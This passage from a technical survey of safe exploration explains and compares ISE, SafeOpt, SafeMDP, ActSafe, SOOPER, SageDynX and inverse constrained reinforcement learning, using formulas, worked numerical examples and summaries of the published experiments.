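H[Ψ(z)] ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c₁r²), with c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

The fit is close. At one, two and three standard deviations the approximation gives 0.438, 0.110 and 0.011 nats. With this substitution the average becomes a standard Gaussian integral, and the gain is

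Î = ln 2 · [ exp(−c₁r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 + c₂q)) · exp(−c₁r²/(1 + c₂q)) ],

where c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.082 and

q = ρ² · σ_n²(x) / (σ_n²(x) + v).

Here ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(z) under the current posterior, and v is the noise variance. The quantity q is the squared correlation between a noisy reading at x and f(z), so it measures how well the reading predicts the safety value at z.

Suppose μ(z) = 0, σ²(x) = 1 and v = 0.1. With a correlation of 0.9, q is 0.736, the square root is 0.530, and the gain is 0.693 × 0.470, or about 0.33 nats. One reading therefore removes nearly half of the uncertainty about a point the agent has not visited. With a correlation of 0.3, q is 0.082 and the gain is about 0.03 nats, roughly a twelfth as much.

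ISE chooses the next measurement by searching over both points at once:

x_{n+1} = argmax over x in S_n of [ max over all z of Î({x, y}; Ψ(z)) ].

The agent will visit x, so x must be safe. It only tries to learn about z without going there, so z can be any point, even one that is as likely to be forbidden as allowed.

The best z is usually neither the nearest point nor the most uncertain one. In the table below, σ²(x) is again 1 and the noise variance is 0.1.

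| Point z | Standard deviations from the limit (r) | Correlation with x | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the edge of the safe set | 2 | 0.9 | 0.058 |
| Somewhat outside | 1 | 0.7 | 0.111 |
| Far outside | 0 | 0.3 | 0.027 |

The middle point gives the largest gain, because the agent is already fairly sure about the first point and a reading at x reveals little about the last.

The formula contains no Lipschitz constant, because the kernel already determines how much the agent learns about one point by measuring another. That leaves one less setting to choose but makes the choice of kernel more important. If the kernel overstates how smooth f is, the agent will overestimate both how much it learns and how much it can certify as safe.

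ISE also searches over x and z without a grid. StageOpt needs one, and Bottero and colleagues gave it 700 points per dimension in their two-dimensional tests, or 490,000 in all. The same spacing in five dimensions would require about 170 trillion points. ISE must instead solve a non-convex optimization problem with twice as many dimensions as the input of f, which its implementation does by gradient ascent from several starting points.

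### What the theorems guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured point satisfies f(x) ≥ 0. This safety guarantee follows from how the agent builds the safe set S_n, so it holds for any rule that picks points only from S_n, including random selection.

The guarantee needs three assumptions. The kernel must suit the true f, in the sense that f belongs to the family of functions the kernel generates. Within that family f must have a bounded norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more than the kernel leads one to expect. The noise must also be of limited size. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a confidence width that is sufficient under these assumptions:

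β_n = B + R √( 2 (ln(e/δ) + γ_n) ),

where B bounds the norm, R bounds the noise, and γ_n is the most information that n readings could provide about the function.

With B = 2, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ_n = 10, the width is 7.3 standard deviations. At that width, the single reading of 2 in the earlier example would not expand the safe set. With the same δ and γ_n, SafeOpt's original formula gives a width of about 1,150 standard deviations at round 100.

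Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used a heuristic width instead, which invalidates the guarantee. They also consider the norm bound very hard to derive from what a designer could reasonably know about f. One of their algorithms drops the norm bound and relies on a Lipschitz constant for safety, which ISE was designed to avoid.

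The 2022 paper also proves that if the safe set stops growing and the posterior means inside it stay within a bound M, the posterior variance eventually falls below any chosen ε throughout the safe set.

To see why, suppose a safe point still has a variance above ε. Measuring it would yield at least some fixed amount of information about its own safety. ISE always chooses the measurement with the largest information gain, so its choice must yield at least as much. But a measurement at x can yield at most ln 2 · σ_n²(x)/v, and the variances at the measured points can't stay large forever, because the total information available from N measurements grows more slowly than N for common kernels.

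The theorem's bound on the number of readings is too loose to predict how many are needed in practice. For ε = 0.1, a noise variance of 0.05 and γ_N = 20, the bound is about 32,000 readings if M = 1 and about 30 billion if M = 2.

The 2022 theorem covers only a safe set that has stopped growing and doesn't establish how large that set will be, so it also doesn't guarantee that the agent finds every point it could safely have certified. Sui and colleagues had already proved a stronger result for SafeOpt. With high probability, the algorithm gets within ε of the best value in the region it can safely reach, after a bounded number of rounds.

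The 2024 paper closes much of this gap for finite domains. It defines the reachable region by starting with x_0 and repeatedly adding the points that every sufficiently accurate model would certify. A model counts as accurate if its confidence intervals contain the true f and are narrow, to within ε, over the region reached so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ISE rule eventually certifies this whole region. The algorithm also runs on continuous domains, but the proof doesn't extend to them.

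### Tests against SafeOpt-style rules

Bottero and colleagues set β_n = 2 in all their 2022 experiments. This gives up the safety guarantee for the whole run and keeps only a guarantee for each measurement. If the Gaussian process is correct, each measured point has at most a 2.3% chance of being forbidden.

Their main experiment compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, under several values of L, and with the quadrotor method's rule, which needs no L. It used 100 two-dimensional functions drawn from a Gaussian process, with 100 measurements on each. All the methods defined the safe set the same way, so they differed only in how they chose measurements.

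ISE certified more of the domain per measurement than StageOpt with its best L, but did about as well as the simpler rule without L. In this test, the benefit of ISE over StageOpt therefore came from not having to tune L. Between one and five in every 10,000 measurements were unsafe, depending on the method.

The one-dimensional function e^(−x) + 0.05 shows the effect of a badly chosen L. The function is safe everywhere, but flattens out just above the limit towards the right. If L is too small, StageOpt treats almost every point as an expander and wastes measurements on the left, where points are clearly safe. If L is too large, StageOpt may find no expanders. For example, with an optimistic estimate of 0.1 and L = 10, a measurement could certify only points within 0.01, and a grid with wider spacing has no other points that close.

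Two control tasks tested ISE on functions that did not come from a Gaussian process. For an inverted pendulum, ISE explored values of two controller parameters under a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the pendulum's speed. In the run shown in the paper, it kept choosing values near the edge of the safe set and eventually certified the whole set. For a cart balancing a pole, it explored values of three parameters under a limit of 0.28 radians on the pole's angle. Across 100 runs, ISE and StageOpt were about equally efficient, and both certified the whole safe set.

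On the cart task, an average of 5.5% of ISE's measurements violated the limit, compared with 5.0% of StageOpt's. The difference is within the reported error, but both rates are more than double the 2.3% ceiling the model predicted. The Gaussian process must therefore have been overconfident about this task, and choosing more informative measurements did not correct that.

### When the noise is uneven

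A rule based on posterior variance can choose poorly when some places give noisier readings than others. Suppose two unmeasured points each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with points that are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The noise variance is 0.05 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. The variance rule scores them equally, but the ISE formula gives an information gain of 0.35 nats for a reading at the first and 0.21 nats for one at the second.

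After one reading at each point, the variance has fallen to about 0.05 at the quiet point but only to 0.33 at the noisy one, so the variance rule chooses the noisy point next. If the correlations are still equal, another reading at the quiet point would be more informative.

Bottero and colleagues tested this in nine and ten dimensions with the same two noise levels, one in each half of the domain. The safety function had two equally high peaks, one on each side of a safe start at the origin. Because a full search would take a lot of computation in so many dimensions, every method searched along randomly chosen lines. The score was the gap between the best value found in the current safe set and the true safe optimum.

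Over 70 runs, ISE needed fewer measurements on average to close this gap than either the StageOpt-style rule or the rule without L. It certified regions further from the origin, while the variance-based methods stayed in a smaller neighbourhood. The 2024 paper repeated the test in four and six dimensions with 30 runs, using ISE-BO, which adds a search for the best safe point. ISE-BO again outperformed SafeOpt, which sampled the quiet and noisy halves about equally often.

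These tests show that ignoring noise hurts performance, but they don't isolate the benefit of choosing measurements for what they reveal about another point's safety. Ordinary information gain about f(x) also favours the less noisy half, and neither paper tested a rule that used it. Comparing ISE with such a rule would show how much of the improvement comes from ISE's indicator Ψ(z) and how much from accounting for noise.

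### Related and more recent methods

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) presents ITL, a close relative of ISE that chooses safe measurements based on how much information they give about the values of f at a set of target points. For safe optimization, the targets are the points that could still be the best. ITL therefore expands the safe set only in directions that might matter for the task, whereas SafeOpt expands it in every direction. ITL can also adapt to the local smoothness of f instead of using one constant L throughout.

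Several methods from 2025 and 2026 still use SafeOpt's sets or reward variance. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies SafeOpt's approach to target returns, the total rewards that a trained policy should aim for. It uses a Lipschitz constant to certify targets as safe, tries the most uncertain of these, and switches to maximizing reward once the remaining uncertainty falls below a tolerance. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) keeps SafeOpt's Lipschitz-based safe set and its expanders but aims to reduce the computation they require.

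*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) changes the uncertainty bounds and keeps a safe set modelled on SafeOpt's. The algorithm can try a point only if it passes the lower-bound test for every constraint, and the paper proves safety at each iteration.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) aims to maximize information and lists mutual information as one possible measure of it. In practice, its controller steers toward high variance, and a separate safety layer filters the controller's actions. The unknown is the part of the dynamics missing from the existing model, so the bonus rewards information about the dynamics, not about the limit itself.

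## Exploring safely when actions have lasting consequences

SafeOpt and ISE can measure any certified point directly. A rover has to drive to each point it measures, so every move on the way must be safe, and it needs a way out afterwards. Suppose the rover can go down a drop of any height but can climb only one level at a time. It can enter a cell at height 2 from a neighbouring cell at height 4, but it can't climb straight back. If a cell at height 3 connects the two, it can return in two moves. If every cell around it is higher than 3, the rover is trapped and can't gather any more evidence.

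Most guarantees for exploration algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this assumption fails for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much.

### A required probability of return

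Moldovan and Abbeel constrain exploration to preserve the agent's ability to return to its starting state. They assume that someone may recall the agent there at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then reach the starting state with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected total of task reward and exploration bonus. Here δ is a probability of success, whereas in the guarantee for ISE it was a probability of failure.

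Simpler definitions of safety don't work. A list of safe states and actions doesn't account for how risk accumulates with repetition. If a move has a 5% chance of a fatal slip, the agent has a 95% chance of surviving one attempt but only a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Requiring only that a route home exists also fails, because the agent may not know which route it is. If one of two exits leads home and the other into a pit, an agent that can't tell them apart has an even chance of choosing the wrong one.

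Planning with the average dynamics also fails. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a wall blocks the route home. Under the average model, each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually get home. But if the wall exists, it blocks every attempt.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead constrain a lower bound on the probability of returning. To compute it, they plan with the average dynamics and subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move has probability p of always working and otherwise never works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt.

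Their gridworld shows the effect of δ. Each cell has a height from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the agent climbs and descends by the same rule as the rover above. When it enters a cell, it sees the heights of the surrounding cells, and the bonus for a move is proportional to the number of unseen cells the move would reveal. In one map, the bonuses are much higher to the east, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen cell would block the way back, so the true probability of return is 0.8.

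With δ = 1, the agent doesn't go east. It also stays away at δ = 0.8, because the lower bound is too cautious. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the expected number of attempts under the average model is 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the lower bound is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The agent therefore goes east only if δ is about 0.6 or lower. In randomly generated maps, agents with the return constraint explored more of the map, because agents without it tended to get stuck.

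Moldovan and Abbeel got a similar result with a simulated Mars rover. It explored a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into squares 20 metres wide, for 15,000 steps. It could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees. They measured how far the entropy of the rover's height map fell.

| Required probability of return (δ) | Fall in entropy of the height map |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
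| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the information it gathered almost fivefold, but at 0.70 the constraint allows a 30% chance that the rover can't return when recalled. A constraint based on the average dynamics did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98.

The bonus in this test approximates the information that a move would provide about terrain heights, and therefore about the dynamics, because the heights determine which moves are possible. The bonus is a sum over squares of the variance of the square's height divided by the noise variance of a measurement from the rover's new position. The approximation is good only when these ratios are small. For an unmeasured square 20 metres away, the ratio is at least 142, and the exact gain at a ratio of 142 is ½ ln(1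 + 142), or about 2.5 nats. The bonus therefore favours highly uncertain squares nearby far more strongly than information gain would.

### Safe to enter, possible to reach, possible to leave

Planning with the return constraint took about 5 to 11 seconds per step on the Mars grid, compared with 1.6 seconds without it. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues developed for their rover, reduces the computation by treating safety and routes separately. It is given where each move leads and uses a Gaussian process to predict the unknown safety values.

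A new state joins the safe set only if it meets three conditions. The Gaussian process must certify it as safe, using readings from other states and a Lipschitz constant. The rover must be able to reach it in one move from the current safe set. The rover must also be able to return from it to the current safe set by passing only through certified states, which may include states it has never visited. In the earlier example, the rover may enter the cell at height 2 once it has certified the cell at height 3 as a way out.

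SafeMDP considers only expanders, the states where an optimistic measurement would certify at least one new state as safe, whereas SafeOpt also measures potential maximizers. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, and the rover takes the shortest safe path there. Because the algorithm selects by uncertainty about the safety value at the measured state and ignores travel distance, it would send the rover a hundred moves away to a state only slightly more uncertain than one next to the rover.

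With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again the probability of failure, the rover never violates the constraint. After a finite number of readings, it also certifies every state that any algorithm could safely certify from the same start with a measurement accuracy of ε. The bound on the number of readings grows with the size of the safely reachable region and with 1/ε². The proof assumes that every move has one known outcome, so it does not cover a rover that sometimes slips.

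Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into cells one metre wide. They limited climbs to 25 degrees, below the rover's maximum of 30 degrees. In 525 iterations, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without entering the crater in one corner.

Simpler versions of SafeMDP did much worse. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. Another version kept both conditions but measured the most uncertain safe move anywhere, and it explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. It rewarded the same kind of uncertainty as SafeMDP, so SafeMDP's advantage over this version came from considering only expanders.

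The rover's confidence intervals were much narrower than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the width at √2 (about 1.4) standard deviations, so a certified move could have up to an 8% chance of being unsafe even if the Gaussian process were correct.

### ActSafe and the set of plausible models

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the agent knows the cost function but not the dynamics. A robot may know that each collision has a cost of 1 but not how its motors will respond to a command, so it has to learn which policies incur cost. Each episode lasts T steps, after which the robot is reset to its starting state, so it doesn't need to find its own way back. Its actions still have lasting consequences within an episode, because an early turn can make a later collision unavoidable.

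The next state is f*(s, a) plus random noise, where f* is the unknown dynamics function. After n episodes, the agent has a prediction μ_n(s, a) and a standard deviation σ_n(s, a) for each component of the next state. A model f is plausible if every component j satisfies

|f_j(s, a) − μ_{n,j}(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_{n,j}(s, a)

for every state and action, in this episode and all earlier ones. The set of plausible models, M_n, can therefore only shrink.

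The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected total cost under the worst plausible model:

P_n(π) = max over f in M_n of J_c(π, f).

Suppose the robot slides one, two, three or four cells on wet ground, depending on which of four models is correct, and water is four cells away. Entering the water has a cost of 1, and the limit d is 0. A policy of sliding towards the water has a cost of 0 under three of the models and 1 under the fourth, so its pessimistic cost is 1 and the robot may not use it. If a test slide elsewhere stops after two cells, only the two-cell model remains plausible. The policy's pessimistic cost then falls to 0, and the robot may use it despite never having slid towards the water.

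### Expanding the set of safe policies

ActSafe begins with a set of policies known to be safe, which might come from a simulator or demonstrations. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D is an upper bound on the extra cost of changing from π′ to π. If the pessimistic cost of π′ is 15, D is 8 and the limit is 25, the new policy joins. Had the pessimistic cost been 20, it would have had to wait until the agent had narrowed the plausible models.

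The distance D is very cautious because a small change in one action can alter every later state. If the two policies' actions differ by Δ at each step, the main term of D is

T² · C_max · L_f · Δ / √v,

where C_max is the highest cost per step, L_f limits how strongly the next state depends on the action, and v is the noise variance. With T = 100, C_max = 1, L_f = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the actions may differ by only about 0.00001 if D is to stay below 1. As and colleagues acknowledge that this expansion rule is difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces. They use it to show that the agent must reduce its uncertainty about policies it already considers safe before it can certify others.

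The exploration bonus serves this purpose. In each episode, the agent chooses a policy and a plausible model to maximize

E[ Σ_t ‖σ_{n−1}(s_t, a_t)‖ ],

where the policy must come from the safe set. The norm ‖σ‖ combines the uncertainties about the components of the next state, so standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 give a bonus of 0.5. The agent plans with two models at once. It uses the plausible model that leads to the most uncertain states when it computes the bonus, but the worst plausible model when it checks the cost.

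This bonus is a proxy for information gain about the dynamics, and the two can rank trajectories differently. Suppose the model predicts one number, the noise variance is 1, and a reading at one step doesn't reduce uncertainty at another. If the model's standard deviation is 3 at one step of a trajectory and 0 elsewhere, the bonus is 3 and the trajectory yields 1.66 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.4 at each of ten steps, the bonus is 4 but the trajectory yields 1.07 bits. ActSafe's bonus is therefore higher for the second trajectory, although it provides less information.

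The bonus also doesn't account for which parts of the dynamics affect the cost, so the safe set expands only as a by-product of learning the dynamics everywhere safe policies can reach. ISE instead chooses each measurement for the information it gives about whether another point is safe.

After a fixed number of episodes, n*, the agent stops collecting the bonus and maximizes task reward within its safe set. As and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses keeps its expected cost within the limit. After n* episodes, the chosen policy also earns within ε of the best expected reward in the region that the agent can reach through H rounds of expansion. The required number of episodes satisfies

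n* / (γ_{n*} β_{n*}⁴) ≥ K (H + 1) T⁶ / ε²,

where γ_n is the most information that n episodes could provide about the dynamics and K collects the remaining constants. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64. The theorem therefore establishes that a finite number of episodes is enough, but the number it gives is far too large to use as a training budget.

### The practical version of ActSafe

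The implemented versions of ActSafe replace the parts that are too hard to compute. With a Gaussian process model, the agent simulates several trajectories for each plan and uses the highest cost among them as the pessimistic estimate. For tasks with camera images, it trains an ensemble of world models, which are neural networks that compress the images into an internal state and predict how that state will change. It uses the disagreement between these networks as σ_n.

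With world models, the pessimistic cost becomes

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + κ ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ],

where κ sets how heavily uncertainty counts as cost. The theory provides a value of κ that makes this a true upper bound, but As and colleagues choose it by tuning. The same uncertainty therefore earns the agent a bonus and uses up its cost budget. With a limit of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps, κ = 1 and no discounting, a policy that never incurs real cost may have an average uncertainty of at most 0.025 per step. The agent can visit a few very uncertain states or many slightly uncertain ones, but it can't spend a whole episode in places it doesn't understand.

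The theorem's guarantee does not extend to this version. Randomly initialized networks can't predict which actions are safe, so As and colleagues don't enforce the limit during a warm-up covering the first 200,000 of 5 million steps. In the later reward-seeking phase, the practical version chooses the policy with the best reward under any plausible model, whereas the theorem covers the policy with the best worst-case reward.

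Safety also depends on the planner. ActSafe uses a logarithmic barrier, a term that grows without bound as the estimated cost approaches the limit d. In the paper's experiments, the agent exceeded this limit during learning, even after the warm-up, when the barrier was replaced with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to penalize excess cost.

### ActSafe's experiments

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, with ten episodes of exploration. The pendulum's angular velocity was not allowed to exceed 6. ActSafe never violated the constraint during learning. A version that planned with the mean model alone did violate it, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm that explores where the dynamics are uncertain, with no safety constraint. ActSafe earned less final reward than either.

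As and colleagues tested ActSafe in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a total cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. In runs with ten random seeds on a simple robot that navigates from camera images, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three existing methods, one of which, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. Results were similar on a four-legged robot, with ActSafe moderately behind LAMBDA in reward. As and colleagues left out the box-pushing task for this robot because all the baselines failed to solve it.

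To test the bonus itself, As and colleagues made the task rewards sparse. In the button task, for example, the robot earned a reward only within 0.1 units of the button. They compared ActSafe with a greedy version that collected data by pursuing task reward alone. ActSafe earned substantially more reward on all three tasks and exceeded the cost limit once, on the goal-reaching task.

On a sparse-reward cart-and-pole task with a cost limit of 100 over 1,000 steps, neither greedy exploration nor uniformly random actions produced a useful policy, even though the random agent was allowed to explore unsafely. An agent that added the uncertainty bonus to its task reward learned a useful policy, but ActSafe, which optimized only the bonus at first, did better.

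These results support seeking information about the dynamics when task reward is rare. They are weaker evidence that the bonus helps by expanding the safe set, because it might only have helped the agent find a rewarding state that its initial safe policies could already reach. Measuring how the set of certified policies grew under each method would distinguish the two explanations.

The constraint can speed up learning. On the sparse cart task, ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored unsafe regions that contained no reward. This advantage depends on the rewarding states being safe.

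In another experiment, As and colleagues replaced the warm-up with training in a simulator. After 300,000 steps, the agent moved to a version of the task with different motor gearing or floor damping. Without both pessimism and the barrier planner, it did not always stay within the limit after the change.

### Two later designs

Wendl and colleagues object that ActSafe first trains a policy unrelated to the task in a separate exploration stage, during which task performance can be arbitrarily poor. Their method, SOOPER, learns the task from the first episode and relies on a cautious prior policy for safety. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the resets between episodes, so its agent, SageDynX, has to learn from a single unbroken run.

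All three methods guarantee safety with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming the dynamics are smooth and suit the chosen kernel. They differ in their other assumptions and guarantees.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SageDynX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Expected total cost per episode | Expected discounted total cost | Known limits on states and actions at every step |
| Resets | After every episode | After every episode | None |
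| Safe starting point | A set of safe policies | A cautious policy that can take over in any state | A region where the agent can stay and move about safely |
| Noise | Gaussian | Gaussian | Bounded |
| Task performance | Near-optimal at the end | Total reward lost grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Near-optimal at the end |

SOOPER checks each action before the agent takes it. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy takes over. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 15 and the estimate is 12. The total is 27, so the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the estimate to 8, the total falls to 23 and the agent can take the same action.

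The agent improves its policy in a learned simulation that ends whenever the prior policy would take over. At that point, the agent receives a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the task reward the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 40 and a different safe route earns 60, the agent learns to take the different route. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

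At every other step, the agent in the simulation receives

r(s, a) + (η_explore + η_expand) ‖σ_n(s, a)‖,

where the two bonus weights cover the search for reward and the expansion of the safe set. The uncertainty again concerns the dynamics. Because the task reward is always present, Wendl and colleagues can bound the total reward lost across N episodes. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the most information that the data could provide about the dynamics. For the average loss per episode to approach zero, Γ must grow more slowly than about N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics.

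From every state, the prior policy's expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong condition. A cautious driving policy might meet it on an open road but not at high speed just before a bend, where the best policy brakes more skilfully.

In five tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It matched or outperformed the baselines that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car's reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and its cost stayed within the limit. The main comparisons did not include ActSafe, so they don't show whether combining the two stages improves on ActSafe.

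SageDynX can't rely on a reset if it makes a bad move. So before each trip, it finds a policy that, under every plausible model, keeps every state and action within the limits and ends in the known safe region. Under at least one of those models, the policy must also visit a point where the uncertainty w_n exceeds a threshold. Here, w_n is the full width of the widest confidence interval among the components of the next state.

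The agent may never reach the uncertain point, because the model it used to plan the route may be wrong, but it learns something either way. Suppose that the noise is at most 0.01 and the dynamics can magnify a deviation by a factor of 1.2 per step. If the model's error is at most 0.05 at every step, the real and planned trajectories can differ by at most 0.06 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³ + 1.2⁴), or about 0.45, after five steps. A larger difference means that the error exceeded 0.05 at some step. If the difference is smaller, the agent has passed close to the uncertain point and measured the dynamics there.

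After taking an informative measurement, SageDynX can plan its next trip from where it is. It keeps a safe route back to the known region but doesn't have to use it. SafeMDP also requires a return path without making its rover return after each reading, but it assumes the result of every move is known. SageDynX doesn't, so its return policy has to work under every plausible model.

Mutual information limits the number of trips, by much the same argument as for ISE's measurements. Each trip passes through at least one point where the uncertainty is at least ε_c, but the total information available from n trips, γ_n, grows too slowly for such trips to continue forever. Prajapat and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most n* trips, where n* is the largest integer satisfying

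n* / (β_{n*} γ_{n*}) ≤ 8H_c / ( ε_c² ln(1 + H_c/v) ).

In this formula, β_n is the square of the confidence width, H_c is the number of steps per trip and v is the noise variance. With 20 steps per trip, a noise variance of 0.01, an ε_c of 0.1 and β_nγ_n equal to 50, the bound is about 105,000 trips, or 2.1 million steps. Halving ε_c multiplies the bound by at least four. Prajapat and colleagues show that for the squared exponential kernel, which is common and very smooth, no algorithm's sample count could grow much more slowly as the tolerance shrinks. For the rougher Matérn kernels, a larger gap remains between their bound and the best possible one.

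These figures describe the worst case, in which the agent must learn the dynamics everywhere it can safely go. SageDynX can stop exploring earlier, once the best reward under any plausible model is close to a reward it can guarantee with a policy that is safe under every plausible model. At that point, more information about the dynamics could improve the task reward only slightly. Prajapat and colleagues report rapid convergence to near-optimal behaviour in autonomous racing and drone navigation, without loss of safety. The guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so the agent cannot reach a better policy that is separated from these by unsafe ones.

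## Learning constraints from demonstrations and human labels

SafeOpt and ISE measure a safety value, and ActSafe starts with a known cost function. An agent with neither safety measurements nor a known cost function has to learn the constraint from people, through either expert demonstrations or labels of behaviour.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the first approach. The agent knows the task reward and assumes that the expert earns as much of it as the constraint allows. It therefore infers that any route that would have earned more violates the constraint.

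### A detour on a small grid

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on this grid:

| W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | E | F |
| Start | A | B | Goal |

An agent earns 1 for entering the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9, so arriving in three moves is worth 0.81 and arriving in five is worth 0.656. An expert takes the five-move route through C, D, E and F, although the route through A and B would take only three. If the cost limit is zero, at least one of A and B must be forbidden.

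The demonstration doesn't show exactly which cells are forbidden. It also gives no information about the top row, because any route through that row takes at least seven moves and the expert would avoid it even if it were allowed. Of the 64 ways to divide the six unvisited cells into allowed and forbidden, 48 fit what the expert did.

A route that earns the same as the expert's is weaker evidence. The robot could also reach the goal in five moves through C, D, E and B. In a preprint of *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) treated such a route as a certain violation if it left the expert's path. On their poster for the published version, they corrected this to say that such a route may or may not violate the constraint, because the expert may simply have picked one of two equally good routes.

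A demonstration can still shift the probabilities when several allowed routes are equally short. Suppose the expert chooses uniformly at random among the shortest allowed routes. If only A or only B is forbidden, there are two such routes, and the expert takes the one through F half the time. If both are forbidden, the route through F is the only one, so the expert always takes it. If the three cases start out equally likely, seeing the expert go through F raises the probability that both cells are forbidden from 1/3 to 1/2.

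So far we have assumed that the robot knows the map. If a wall separates A from B, the expert had to take a detour, so the detour is no evidence of a constraint. A robot that doesn't know the map can explore to learn which routes the expert could have taken.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance of a wall, and A and B each have a 50% chance of being forbidden. After the robot sees the expert take five moves, the probability that at least one of the two cells is forbidden is 0.86. If the robot then finds no wall, the probability rises to 1. If it finds a wall, the probability returns to its initial value of 0.75. Checking for the wall yields 0.99 bits about the dynamics but only 0.13 bits about whether the shortcut is forbidden, and the robot may have to enter A or B to check.

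### The feasible cost set

Yue and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward and the cost limit but not the dynamics. Each time the agent visits a state, it sees a sample of what the expert would do in that state and where its own action leads. This gives it much more information than recordings of a few expert journeys would. On the grid, the robot could stand in A and find out what the expert would do from there, even if the expert would never enter A.

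Their method doesn't try to identify a single true constraint. It recovers the feasible cost set, which contains every cost function that makes the expert's policy optimal while forbidding no more than is needed to explain it. Whether a move is forbidden depends on its reward advantage,

A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s),

where Q_r is the total reward from taking action a and then following the expert, and V_r is the total from following the expert all along. With a cost limit of zero, a move has a positive cost if the expert never makes it and its reward advantage is positive. All other moves cost nothing.

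The table applies this rule to the grid, assuming no wall and an expert who takes the upper route whenever there is a tie.

| Truly forbidden | Expert's move from A | Move that beats the expert | Cell identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | To B | Start to A (0.81 against 0.656) | A |
| B only | To D | A to B (0.9 against 0.729) | B |
| A and B | To D | A to B (0.9 against 0.729) | B only |

In the last case the robot never learns that A is forbidden. An expert in A would still avoid B, so entering A doesn't shorten the journey, and once B is banned, also banning A explains nothing more. But the route through A, D, E and F earns the same reward as the expert's, so a robot that relies on the inferred constraint might take that route and violate the true constraint.

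The size of the costs also remains open. The general formula is

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) A_r(s, a) + V_c(s) − γ E[ V_c(s′) ],

where ζ sets the scale of the penalty and V_c is the expert's expected future cost. With a limit of zero, V_c disappears, and any positive ζ forbids the same moves. With a positive limit, the method needs a further assumption, that the expert's policy is deterministic. If the expert mixed several actions, the agent could observe that their average cost fits the budget but not how much each one costs.

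### How errors in the model become errors in the constraint

The agent has to estimate both the dynamics P and the expert's policy from a limited number of visits. For any cost function c in the true feasible set, Yue and colleagues prove that the estimated set contains a cost function ĉ with

|c − ĉ| ≤ γ |(P − P̂) V_c| + ζ |A_r − Â_r|,

where a hat marks an estimate. The error in the reward advantage comes partly from the dynamics and partly from the expert's policy. If the robot is wrong about where a move leads, or about what the expert would do next, it misjudges which routes would have beaten the expert's.

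These mistakes have different consequences. If the robot mistakes a wall between A and B for an opening, it infers a constraint that doesn't exist, but the wall would have stopped it anyway. If it mistakes an opening for a wall, the supposed wall explains the demonstrator's detour, so the robot infers no constraint. It may then take the forbidden shortcut when it later discovers the opening.

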